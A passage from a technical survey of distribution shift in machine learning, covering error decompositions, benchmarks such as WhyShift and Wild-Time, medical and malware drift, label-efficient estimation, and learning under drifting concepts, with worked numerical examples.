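Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in source and target. Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be the classifier's error rates on x in source and target. The rise in the overall error rate is then the sum of three steps:

$$E_Q[r_Q] - E_P[r_P] = \underbrace{E_M[r_P] - E_P[r_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{E_M[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{relation}} + \underbrace{E_Q[r_Q] - E_M[r_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

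For example, take a classifier that predicts whether people have a job:

| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the target | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the shared distribution | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate in the source | 10% | 30% |
| Error rate in the target | 10% | 50% |

The overall error rate is 14% in the source and 42% in the target. With the shared mix of people, it is 20% at the source error rates and 30% at the target ones. The steps from 14% to 20%, 30% and then 42% add 6, 10 and 12 percentage points. DISDE attributes the first and last steps, 18 of the 28 points, to the inputs and the middle 10 to the relation.

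This split is partly a convention. If only the mix of people had changed, the target error would have been 26%, so the changed relation accounted for 16 points. DISDE attributes six of those points to the change in inputs, because its last step uses the target error rates. Cai and colleagues tried several shared distributions and report that their conclusions did not depend much on the choice.

To estimate the terms, an analyst trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Source items that look like target items get more weight, as do target items that look like source items. The method needs labelled target items, though fewer than training a new model would, so an analyst can use it to diagnose a failure but not to give warning of one when no labels arrive. It measures the harm from a changed relation, which can be zero even if many labels have changed, as in the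 earlier example with six inputs.

Cai and colleagues also used DISDE to find out why feature alignment had failed on satellite images. The training images were taken before 2013 and the target images in 2016 or later. The network with aligned features lost less accuracy to changes in the features than an ordinarily trained network did, but it lost much more to changes in the relation between features and labels, and overall it did no better. Zhao and colleagues had described this danger with a small counterexample.

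### Differences between places

The largest application of DISDE is WhyShift, a benchmark from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Three of its five datasets come from the US census and concern income, whether people recently moved house, and whether they have public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. The benchmark has 22 settings, each with one source and one or more targets, and the researchers concentrated on seven of them. They compared 22 learning methods, with 200 configurations of each for every source-target pair they selected, and trained more than 86,000 models.

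The table shows one pair from each of the seven settings. The drop and its split are for the best configuration of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. R² measures how well a straight line predicts a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Source and target | Prediction | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
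| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moved house | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York State, 2010 to 2017 | Public insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Mostly younger to mostly older people | Income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

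Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair by resampling people from California, but the others are natural. The changed relation accounts for most of the drop in all five comparisons between places and for less than a point in the one comparison between years. A single pair is little evidence about time in general, but it suggests that results on differences between states may not apply to a model used in one state over time.

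Across all pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, the changed relation accounts for over half of the drop in 87.2% of cases and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, with P(Y|X) as the main cause in 80% of pairs, and does not explain the difference. It is also unclear how many pairs had a drop of more than 8 points. The paper gives 169 both for these pairs and for all possible pairs in the seven settings, although the drop from 2010 to 2017 was only 6.4 points.

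These percentages describe only harmful shifts, because the count leaves out every pair in which the model still performed well. The 169 pairs are also not all independent. Three census settings with 50 targets each supply 150 of them, and all 50 targets in a setting share one source state. If that state is California, for example, and its labour market is unusual, the relation between people's characteristics and their income will seem to change in every comparison.

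The R² column shows that when a change in the inputs causes most of the drop, models that are more accurate in the source also tend to be more accurate in the target, so an engineer can choose between them without target labels. This correlation is much weaker when P(Y|X) changes. Between California and Oregon, source accuracy barely predicts target accuracy.

None of the robust methods solved the problem. Distributionally robust training was competitive in three of the seven settings and fell behind in the others, and its results depended heavily on the configuration. Methods for imbalanced classes and for fairness did about as well as XGBoost, on which they were built. Ensembles of decision trees had high target accuracy in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy dropped as much as other models' did, so their advantage may simply come from fitting the source better. The distributionally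 robust methods used neural networks while many of the others used XGBoost, so part of the difference between methods may come from the underlying model. Distributionally robust methods and tree ensembles both improved noticeably when Liu and colleagues used target labels to choose the configuration.

### When a column is missing

Liu and colleagues suspect that P(Y|X) changes so often in these tables because important variables are missing from them. Cai and colleagues had shown how this works by training a classifier in West Virginia to predict whether people have a job, deliberately leaving out their education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Using DISDE, they attributed much of the drop to a changed relation. When they trained a new classifier in West Virginia with education included, it was 70% accurate in Maryland.

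Something similar happened between California and Puerto Rico, this time with a variable missing from the original dataset. Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose predicted income differed most between models fitted to the two places, and found college graduates in fields such as management, finance and education. They guessed that language might matter in these jobs, since Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico. When they added English proficiency from the census database, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference between California and South Dakota.

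So whether P(Y|X) has changed depends partly on which columns the table has. DISDE cannot distinguish an employer in Puerto Rico who pays differently for the same skills from one who pays the same for skills the table does not record. Adding a variable can settle the question if the drop then disappears, as it nearly did here. If the drop remains, the rule may have changed or another variable may be missing, and the data do not show which. Both examples are also favourable, because somebody thought of the right variable and could obtain it.

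This explanation implies that the relation should change less for images and texts, because they usually contain most of what a person needs to label them. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the same distinction and points out that people label different images consistently. The explanation covers missing variables but not revised definitions, which can change a text's label even if nothing is missing from the text.

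### Changes over the years

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collected five datasets with dates, trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. One dataset, of hospital records, supplies two tasks. The table shows how ordinary training performs on held-out items from the training years and on later years. The last column shows the best result among twelve other methods, including invariance methods, continual learning and averaging the weights of several models. Figures are accuracies in percent, except in the row on deaths, which gives the AUC multiplied by 100.

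| Task | Training years | Later years | Later years, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

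Ordinary training lost an average of 11.5 points, or about 15% of its original score. The paper's headline figure is a 20% drop, which may include other methods. The last column overstates how well the alternatives perform, because it shows the best one for each task, chosen after the results were known, and the best one varies from task to task. No method beat ordinary training on all six tasks, and even the best alternatives recovered only part of the loss.

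Wild-Time shows that old models can deteriorate badly, but not how often they do. Yao and colleagues chose datasets in which performance fell substantially and gradually, which excluded any dataset on which an old model still worked. They also did not separate the losses caused by changed inputs from those caused by changed relations. The cause probably differs between tasks. In the photograph task, hairstyles and photography changed between the 1930s and the 2010s, which affects the inputs. In the research-paper task, the phrase "neural network attack" used to indicate computer security but later became more common in machine learning, so the same words came to indicate a different label. Deterioration was not always steady, since models trained on photographs from before 1970 did better on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

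*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) comes closer to measuring frequency, because the researchers did not select outcomes for having changed. They examined 242 common diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures, mostly among patients in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, and compared both on new patients from the current year. They counted a shift if the newer model was better by a statistically significant and medically relevant margin. This is fairer than comparing an old model's accuracy across two years, since the second year may be harder to predict. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and a newly trained one also reaches only 80%, replacing the old model would not improve accuracy.

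Of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year between 2015 and 2020, 9.7% showed a shift for the whole population. If such shifts were independent from year to year, a model left unchanged for five years would have a 40% chance of encountering at least one. These shifts may not all involve a change in the relation between inputs and labels, because the researchers' case studies include changes in class frequencies and in inputs.

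In 93.0% of the combinations, there was a shift in some group of patients. This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because the algorithm searches for patients on whom the older model does worse and may use the outcome itself to define the group. Ji and colleagues tested each group on data not used in the search, so chance does not explain the shifts, but a group can still be small, and the older model may do slightly better for everyone else. The result does show that a model's average performance can stay stable even when the model has become outdated for some patients.

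The newest benchmarks extend these tests to newer models but add little about the cause of the losses. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models pretrained on many real or artificial tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table, these models predict the missing labels without further training. The tests used three of the 15 tasks in TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt. Depending on the task, the AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower in the target. Models whose training included real tables scored higher, but their scores did not fall less.

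The biggest losses came in predicting high levels of lead in children's blood, where the source and target children differed in household poverty. The smallest came in a task about voting, where the source and target differed by region. The third task, about repaying home loans, supposedly involved a label shift. A pure label shift cannot change the AUC of a fixed classifier, because the AUC compares random positive items with random negative ones. Either the borrowers within each class also differed, or the loss was noise, which is possible because the source test set had only 278 people. None of the three tasks compares earlier years with later ones. *Drift Happens* (2026) studies neural networks over time, and argues that their robustness depends on the assumptions built into their architecture as well as on the size of the drift.

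### A lower threshold for high blood pressure

Researchers can seldom tell from a benchmark why a relation changed, but in some cases the cause is known. In 2017, American guidelines lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A person whose reading stayed at 134/84 did not have high blood pressure under the old guidelines but did under the new ones.

This case is like the star example, except that the threshold moves down. Suppose that 30% of a population are above the old threshold and another 15% fall between the old and new thresholds. A classifier that predicts the old diagnosis perfectly from other information, such as age, weight and medication, now misses a third of the people who have the condition. Classify and count still returns 0.30, although the true prevalence is now 0.45. As with the star ratings, a hospital can relabel its old records only if it kept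 the readings. The same applies to the many outcomes in the insurance study that depend on a cut point, such as a glucose level above 125 milligrams per decilitre.

Relabelling old data does not work for every new medical rule. Ji and colleagues give the hypothetical example of lowering the starting age for cancer screening from 50 to 45. A model trained on older data is then more likely to miss cancers in people aged 45 to 50. The definition of cancer is the same, but the label records whether a cancer was found, which depends on who was screened. The old records show a 47-year-old with an undetected tumour as healthy, and a new definition cannot correct that label because the person was never tested.

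Revising a definition can also change the data collected afterwards. Doctors may treat people who fall under a new definition of high blood pressure, and treatment changes both their later readings and their risk of illness. Old records relabelled under the new definition would then describe people who had the same condition but did not receive the same care.

### Searches for influenza

Google Flu Trends was in effect a quantifier. It estimated how common influenza was from Google searches, on the assumption that the link between illness and searches would stay the same. Estimates of this kind were very good in 2008, but in 2013 the same model predicted twice the actual incidence, as Yao and colleagues recount from a report in *Nature*. The assumed link between having influenza and searching for it no longer held, although the definition of influenza had not changed.

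A small calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that 5% of people have influenza, that 40% of them search for its symptoms, and that 2% of everybody else does so too. The share of people who search is then

$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.039$$

Now suppose worrying news doubles the search rate among healthy people, from 2% to 4%. The share of all people who search rises to 0.058. Adjusted classify and count, still using the old rates, gives an estimate of (0.058 − 0.02) / 0.38 = 0.10, twice the true figure. In this invented example, a modest change in the behaviour of healthy people doubles the estimate because they far outnumber the ill.

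Unlike a moved threshold, this change is visible in the inputs because more people search, but an epidemic has the same effect. If 10% of people really had influenza and search habits had stayed the same, 5.8% of people would again be searching, so an alarm on search volume could not distinguish the two cases. More detailed search data might help if worried people and ill people type different things, but using it would again require an assumption about how each group behaves. Checking that assumption requires an independent count of the sick. People could tell that the 2013 estimate was twice as high as it should have been only by comparing it with such a count.

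As with lending after an economic crisis, relabelling the old data would not have helped, because that data did not show how people searched in 2013.

### Malicious apps on Android phones

Classifiers that detect malicious software face several kinds of change at once. *LAMDA* (2025) is a dataset for studying this, with more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. The malicious apps belong to 1,380 families of related programs. *LAMDA* lists three sources of drift: app developers change their habits, Google updates Android's interfaces for apps, and malware writers adapt. It describes the last as the most significant. For example, the malicious program SoumniBot scrambles the file that declares an app's contents and permissions, so that analysis tools cannot read it properly.

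P(Y|X) can change even though a program that steals passwords is malicious in any year, because the features don't record everything a program does. The inputs in *LAMDA* are static features, which describe an app's files without running it. Suppose 1,000 apps request permission to send text messages, and 600 of them are malicious. If 1,000 more harmless apps start to request it, the malicious share falls from 60% to 30%. The share also falls to about 30% if the developers of 430 malicious apps find a way to do without the permission, since 170 of the remaining 570 apps are then malicious.

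The posterior for this feature changes in the same way in both cases, but the classifier makes different errors. In the first case, a classifier that relies on the permission raises many more false alarms. In the second, it misses 430 malicious apps, which now look like apps that never needed the permission. If only one of these changes happened, we could tell which from the permission's frequency, which rises in the first case and falls in the second. But both can happen in the same year, and their effects on the frequency then partly cancel.

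Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, describe each app in several ways, or modalities, and find that agreement between the modalities declines over time. They present their dataset as the largest multi-year, multimodal dataset of its kind. Falling agreement could be a useful warning when labels arrive late, much as disagreement between two adjusted counts is a sign that a shift is not a label shift. However, it does not show which modality has become unreliable, and agreement would not fall if an attacker misled all the modalities in the same direction.

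Past data are also a poor guide to the future when people adapt to the classifier. People who write malware have a reason to make precisely the changes that the current classifier handles badly, so a small average change over ten years gives little assurance about the eleventh. Medical and census data are less exposed to this problem, because blood pressure does not respond to the threshold that doctors choose and people do not fill in census forms to mislead a classifier.

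### Failures that nobody recorded

All the measurements above required target labels, and many failures become public only because a researcher looked for them. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic, a medical-records software company, to predict the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Cai and colleagues recount that hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues compared its predictions with what happened to patients and found it substantially worse than Epic had claimed. This does not show that P(Y|X) had changed, because the patients may have been different or the original claims too optimistic.

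Failures with visible symptoms are easier to find. At the University of Michigan Hospital, another sepsis alert began to raise false alarms in April 2020, and staff had to switch it off. Ji and colleagues report that the cause was a change in the patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, so this well-known failure seems to have come mainly from changed inputs. By contrast, staff may not notice when a model starts to miss patients after the relation changes.

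A list of known failures cannot provide a failure rate, because it leaves out failures in systems that nobody checks. Suppose that the relation changes harmfully for 200 of 1,000 deployed classifiers, and that the operators of only 100 classifiers ever compare predictions with outcomes. If those 100 are typical, their operators find about 20 failures. Dividing by all 1,000 classifiers gives 2%, a tenth of the true rate. Dividing by the 100 gives the correct 20%, but only if they are typical. Operators who check their systems may also maintain them better, which would make the estimate too low, or may have started to check because something already seemed wrong, which would make it too high.

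Even an operator who collects outcomes may see only one kind of error. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay their loans only if it accepted them. Defaults appear in its records within months if some of these borrowers become worse risks. But when applicants it rejects become better risks, it has no loan data to show the change, and the classifier can keep rejecting them for years without a recorded error.

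## How many new labels are needed, and which ones

The star ratings can be used to estimate roughly how many labels the later learning phase proposed by González and colleagues would need. We again assume that the text always reveals the rating, so the old classifier made no mistakes until the shop raised its threshold from three stars to four. It now misclassifies about 20% of the balanced sample.

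### Noticing the change

The classifier is wrong on 20% of reviews, so the chance that n randomly chosen reviews include none of its mistakes is 0.8ⁿ. This is 5.5% for 13 reviews and 4.4% for 14, so labelling 14 gives a more than 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the new rule relabels a small share r of items, the same chance requires about 3/r labels. That is 31 labels for the actual book reviews, where r is 9.4%, and 299 for a change that affects 1% of items.

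One mistake is enough evidence here because the classifier made none before. Most classifiers already make mistakes, so one more is weak evidence of a change. Suppose a classifier was wrong on 10% of items, and the new rule relabels 20% of the items it got right and 20% of those it got wrong. Its error rate rises to 26%. By the usual normal approximation, a test needs about 60 labels to tell 26% from 10% with a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a missed change.

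### Estimating the new prevalence

An estimate needs more labels than an alarm. The simplest method ignores the old classifier and takes the share of positives among n new labels. The variance of a single label is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For a 95% chance of being within 0.05 of the true prevalence,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \times 0.24 \approx 369$$

The old classifier is still right about 80% of reviews, however, and this method makes no use of that. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few new labels with a model's predictions on many unlabelled items. Let f(x) be the old classifier's prediction, N the number of unlabelled reviews and n the number of newly labelled ones. The estimate is

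$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i) - y_i\bigr]$$

The first term is classify and count, which gives 0.6. The second uses the new labels to estimate how far that count is off, which is 0.2 on average, and the difference is 0.4. The variances of the two methods are

$$\text{new labels only: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{prediction-powered: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-Y)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}$$

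With many unlabelled reviews, the last term is negligible. The quantity f − Y is 1 for three-star reviews and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and 246 labels are enough. With only 10,000 unlabelled reviews, 256 labels are needed.

The confidence interval remains valid for large samples however bad the old predictions are, but bad predictions make it wider. If the names of the two classes are swapped, every old prediction is wrong and the variance of f − Y is 0.96. The method then needs about 1,480 labels, four times as many as ignoring the classifier would. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by multiplying the predictions by a weight chosen from the data. According to the paper, this tuned version is essentially never worse than either the untuned method or ignoring the classifier. In the example with swapped names, the best weight is close to −1, which turns the wrong predictions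 into perfect ones. For the star ratings it is 2/3, because two thirds of the reviews that the old classifier calls positive are still positive.

The table gives the number of labels needed for a margin of 0.05, assuming unlimited unlabelled reviews. The book reviews have their original mix of ratings, so their prevalence falls from 0.836 to 0.742.

| Method | Variance per label, balanced sample | Labels, balanced sample | Variance per label, books | Labels, books |
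|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only | 0.240 | 369 | 0.191 | 295 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.160 | 246 | 0.085 | 131 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.133 | 205 | 0.083 | 129 |

The old classifier is more useful for the books because the new definition affects fewer of them. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give a rule of thumb for the tuned method: the predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to their squared correlation with the true labels. The squared correlation is 0.44 for the balanced sample, so 369 labels become about 205 (369 × 0.56). They also show that when labels and predictions are both binary, no asymptotically unbiased estimator based on the same information has a lower variance in large samples. To do better than 205 random labels, the shop would therefore need to know more about each review than the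 old classifier's decision.

The same formulas show how many labels a test needs. For example, a manager might suspect that the share of positive book reviews has fallen. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 0.836 to 0.742, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the manager needs about 171 labels without the old predictions and about 75 with them.

All these figures hold only if the labelled reviews are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. If the shop labels only reviews that led to complaints, the correction will be wrong. The predictions must also come from a model that was not trained on the new labels. An old classifier meets this condition, but a shop training a new one has to divide its labels between training and correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023) avoid a fixed division in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* by using each part of the labelled data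 for both purposes in turn. They found this consistently more powerful than setting some labels aside for training.

### When old labels still help

The shop needs a new classifier to identify which reviews are positive, even if it knows the new prevalence. The number of labels needed to train one depends on how flexible the classifier is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a threshold with a fixed direction and 3 for a straight line in a plane.

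The shop could train on the new labels alone or add the old ones, which are more numerous but partly wrong. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, describe a compromise that gives the average error on the new labels a weight of α and the average error on the old ones a weight of 1 − α. With $n_T$ new labels and $n_S$ old ones, the target error exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

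$$2C\sqrt{d\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{n_T} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_S}\right)} + 2(1-\alpha)\,g$$

with high probability. C is a constant, and g is the divergence between the input distributions plus the best joint error λ. In the star example the divergence is zero, so g is 0.2.

Using only new labels (α = 1) removes the second term but leaves a sampling error of $2C\sqrt{d/n_T}$. Pooling all the old and new labels makes the sampling error tiny if there are many old labels, but leaves a term of about 2g. These two errors are equal when $n_T = C^2 d/g^2$. With C = 1 and d = 10, this is 250 new labels for the balanced reviews and about 1,130 for the books. Pooling in the old labels helps below that number and hurts above it, although the true constants could change the number considerably.

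Estimating g requires new labels. Feng and Tian estimate it from the two labelled samples and pool the samples only if the estimate is below a multiple of $\sqrt{d/n_T}$. The estimate's error is about the same size as this threshold, which is accurate enough to decide whether to pool. The resulting classifier is never much worse than one trained on the new labels alone.

Old labels can remain useful for longer if the new rule has changed only how certain the labels are. Cai and Wei's model describes this case, with an exponent γ that limits how much less certain the old labels may be. If an answer has probability 0.60 under the new rule and γ is 2, its probability under the old rule may be as low as 0.51. Identifying the more likely answer takes on the order of 100 labels when its probability is 0.60, and on the order of 10,000 when it is 0.51.

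Their rate turns this into an effective sample size. Let k be the number of input features and β the smoothness of the posterior, where β = 1 means that it changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. Up to constants, the extra error is

$$\left(n_S^{\frac{2\beta+k}{2\gamma\beta+k}} + n_T\right)^{-\frac{\beta(1+a)}{2\beta+k}}$$

where a is larger if few inputs have a posterior close to one half. To see where the first exponent comes from, consider a classifier that takes a vote among the labels within a distance h of an input. The posterior varies by about $h^\beta$ over this neighbourhood, so the vote can settle only preferences larger than that. It takes about $h^{-(2\beta+k)}$ target labels in total to detect such a preference. In the source the preference may be as weak as $h^{\gamma\beta}$, which takes about $h^{-(2\gamma\beta+k)}$ labels. Eliminating h converts one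 number into the other.

With two features and β = 1, a million source labels are as useful as about a million target labels if γ is 1, 10,000 if γ is 2, and 1,000 if γ is 3. If γ is 2, a hospital with 500 target labels would gain a lot from the source labels, while one with 100,000 would gain little. These equivalences don't apply to the three-star reviews, because their more probable class has changed and more source labels would only make the classifier more confident in the wrong class.

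### Following a rule that keeps moving

When a rule changes gradually, recent labels are more reliable than old ones, and the learner has to decide how far back to go. Let D be the largest share of items whose correct label can change between one label and the next. A classifier trained on the last m labels has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{d/m}$ and an error of at most about mD from labels that are out of date. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

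$$m = \left(\frac{d}{4D^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + mD \approx 1.9\,(dD)^{1/3}$$

With d = 10 and D = 0.00001, the best window has about 2,900 labels and the sum is 0.058 + 0.029, or about 0.09. A window of 500 gives 0.15 because it has too few labels, and a window of 20,000 gives 0.22 because too many of its labels are out of date. These figures ignore constants, so they are better for comparing windows than for predicting error rates.

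The error scales with the cube root of D, so halving it requires dividing D by eight. If the world changes at a fixed speed, that takes eight times as many labels per day.

The theory of this problem goes back to *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994), which assumes that P(X) stays fixed, the labels contain no noise, and the correct rule is always one of the available classifiers. Its algorithm picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on a recent window. For a target error of ε, it tolerates a drift D of up to a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). The paper also proves that for linear boundaries and rectangular boxes, no algorithm can tolerate more than a constant times ε²/d, whatever its computing power. The achievable error is therefore about $\sqrt{dD}$, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor.

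Without noise, the bound is better than the cube root because the sampling error shrinks like d/m. In the example, d/m + mD is smallest at m = 1,000, where it equals 0.02 instead of 0.09. Bartlett studied slowly changing distributions in 1992. In 1998, Long proved the cube-root bound for noisy labels and a joint distribution that may change by a total variation distance of D per step. No algorithm can improve on the order of that bound in general.

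Choosing the window this way requires knowing D, which nobody does in practice. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, showed how to choose it without estimating the drift. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest label. When the window holds the last r labels, the algorithm compares each available classifier's error rate on them with its error rate on the last 2r. If the largest difference is small enough to be sampling noise, it doubles the window, and otherwise it stops. They prove that the result is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window.

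The constant is large, however. Suppose the sampling error is $1/\sqrt{r}$ and the rule suddenly changes for 20% of items. When the last r labels follow the new rule and the r before them follow the old one, the window of the last r labels differs from the window of the last 2r by at most 0.1. The algorithm stops only if the difference exceeds $4/\sqrt{r}$, so it needs more than 1,600 new labels before it discards the old ones. A practical version would probably use a lower threshold and accept a weaker guarantee. For quantifiers, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) studies the related problem of estimating changing class shares from a stream of labels, and its bound adapts to the complexity of the distribution.

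Under the noise-free assumptions, *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) also chooses the window without knowing D. It takes the longest recent stretch on which some classifier makes only a few mistakes. It also shows that, for a line that turns about a fixed centre, an algorithm can guarantee that the share of mistakes falls to zero only if the average drift does too. Otherwise, the classifier continues to make mistakes even if it receives every past label.

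### Sudden changes and late labels

Many systems for labelled streams use a sliding window of fixed length, which works well for the drift it was designed for and badly for other kinds. After the shop raises its threshold, a classifier trained on the last 2,900 labels still classifies three-star reviews as positive until new labels outnumber old ones in the window, which takes about 1,450 labels. A window of 200 needs only about 100, but its sampling error is much larger when the rule is stable.

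An ensemble can combine short and long windows by keeping classifiers trained on windows of different lengths, or on different periods, and giving more weight to those that have recently been accurate. Once the short-window classifier has learned the new threshold, there are 20% of reviews on which it is right and the long-window classifier is wrong. Another 14 labels then have a 95% chance of including at least one of these reviews. The system still has to allow for ordinary mistakes before it shifts its weights, but it need not wait for the long window to fill. Keeping the older classifiers also preserves knowledge that is still valid.

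Late labels cause a different problem. If each label arrives L steps after its item, the rule can change for a further share LD of items in the meantime, and the sum becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + mD + LD$$

The delay adds the same amount for every window, so the best window is still 2,900 labels. Suppose people label 100 items a day and the labels arrive 60 days late. Then LD is 6,000 × 0.00001 = 0.06, which raises the sum from 0.09 to 0.15. Labelling ten times as many items per day would reduce the first two terms to 0.04 but leave the 0.06 unchanged. When labels are this late, getting a few sooner can therefore help more than getting many more with the same delay.

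This is especially true after a sudden change. Say a bank handles 1,000 disputed payments a day, and its classifier starts to misclassify 20% of them. It will make 12,000 mistakes in 60 days. If an investigator checks 14 random payments as soon as they come in, the bank will probably find a mistake on the first day, assuming again that the classifier made none before the change.

Labels may also arrive at different speeds for different classes. Customers report fraudulent payments, but they don't confirm honest ones. If customers report only half of all frauds within a month and the bank counts every other payment as honest, the latest month will seem to have half as much fraud as it had. A classifier trained on those labels will learn a change that did not happen. Waiting until the labels are complete avoids this but makes L larger.

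### Choosing which items to label

Random labels are easy to interpret, but many of them are uninformative. If the shop knows that its threshold can only have risen, reviews that were negative before are still negative, so it can label only those that the old classifier marks as positive. Estimating the new prevalence to within 0.05 then takes 123 labels instead of the tuned method's 205, 82 of which would go to reviews already known to be negative.

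Stronger knowledge reduces the number of labels needed far more. Suppose the shop has its reviews' star ratings and knows that "positive" still means some minimum number of stars between two and five. Labelling a three-star review eliminates two of the four possible thresholds, whichever label it receives. A second label, for a two-star review if the first label was positive or a four-star review if it was negative, identifies the right threshold. The shop can then calculate the new prevalence exactly from its star counts. Labelling one-star or five-star reviews would add nothing, since one-star reviews are negative and five-star reviews are positive under all four thresholds.

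In active learning, an algorithm chooses the items that people label. Common strategies pick the items about which the current classifier is least certain, usually those near its decision boundary. This is efficient when the boundary moves a little, but it can miss a change elsewhere. Suppose the shop begins to count half of its five-star reviews as negative because it suspects that someone paid for them. This affects 10% of reviews in the balanced sample. The classifier is confident about them all, so a strategy that selects only uncertain reviews never picks one whose label would reveal the mistake. Accuracy measured on the selected reviews may even be excellent, because the change affects none of them.

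*Active Learning with Drifting Streaming Data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) proposes strategies that spread the labelling budget over time and choose some items at random, so that changes far from the boundary also have a chance of being found. The larger the share of labels that goes to items near the boundary, the longer it takes to find a change elsewhere. A 95% chance of finding a change that affects 10% of items requires 29 random labels. If half of the budget goes to random items, the system needs 58 labels in total, and if only a tenth does, it needs 290.

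Labelling randomly chosen items also allows an unbiased estimate of the error rate and the prevalence. If items are chosen for their difficulty instead, the analyst has to correct for the selection to get an unbiased estimate. The usual correction weights each labelled item by one over its probability of selection, so an item with a 50% chance of selection counts twice and one with a 2% chance counts 50 times. This requires every item to have some chance of selection, and a few very large weights can make the estimate noisy.

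Hanneke and colleagues reach a similar compromise with an algorithm that repeatedly starts again. Their general algorithm processes the stream in batches of about $\sqrt{d/D}$ items, or 1,000 in the earlier example. At the start of each batch, every available classifier is a candidate. The algorithm requests an item's label only if the remaining candidates disagree about it, and it periodically discards candidates that have made too many mistakes. It therefore requests labels for nearly every item early in a batch, regardless of where the boundary used to be, and later only for items in a shrinking region.

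For linear boundaries through the centre of evenly spread points, they give an efficient version that asks about items in an ever narrower band around the current boundary. It requests labels for a share of items of order

$$\sqrt{dD}\,\left(\ln\frac{1}{dD}\right)^{3/2}$$

With d = 10 and D = 0.00001, the formula gives about 28% before any constants, because the square root, 1%, is multiplied by a logarithmic factor of about 28. The saving is therefore much smaller than the square root alone suggests. A sudden change of the whole rule adds on the order of 1,000 mistakes, about one batch, because the next batch does not depend on the old classifier. These results are theoretical and assume noise-free labels and an unchanging P(X), and the paper does not test them on real streams.

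## Continual learning when some old knowledge has become wrong

A shop that has raised its threshold for a positive review from three stars to four can train its classifier on newly labelled reviews. If most of these are about electronics, a neural network may learn the new threshold but become much worse at classifying book reviews. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and training changes those weights to reduce the error on the current examples, regardless of the effect on others. Most continual learning methods for preventing this protect everything the model has learned, including any part that has since become false.

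### How the usual remedies protect the old rule

Replay keeps a small buffer of old labelled examples and mixes them into later training. In a common version, the learner minimises its average loss on the new examples plus its average loss on the buffer. Suppose the shop's buffer is a random sample of its balanced reviews. Then a fifth of the buffer is three-star reviews labelled "positive", and a fifth of the new data is three-star reviews labelled "negative". The conflicting labels have equal weight, so the loss is lowest when the network gives every three-star review a 0.5 probability of being positive.

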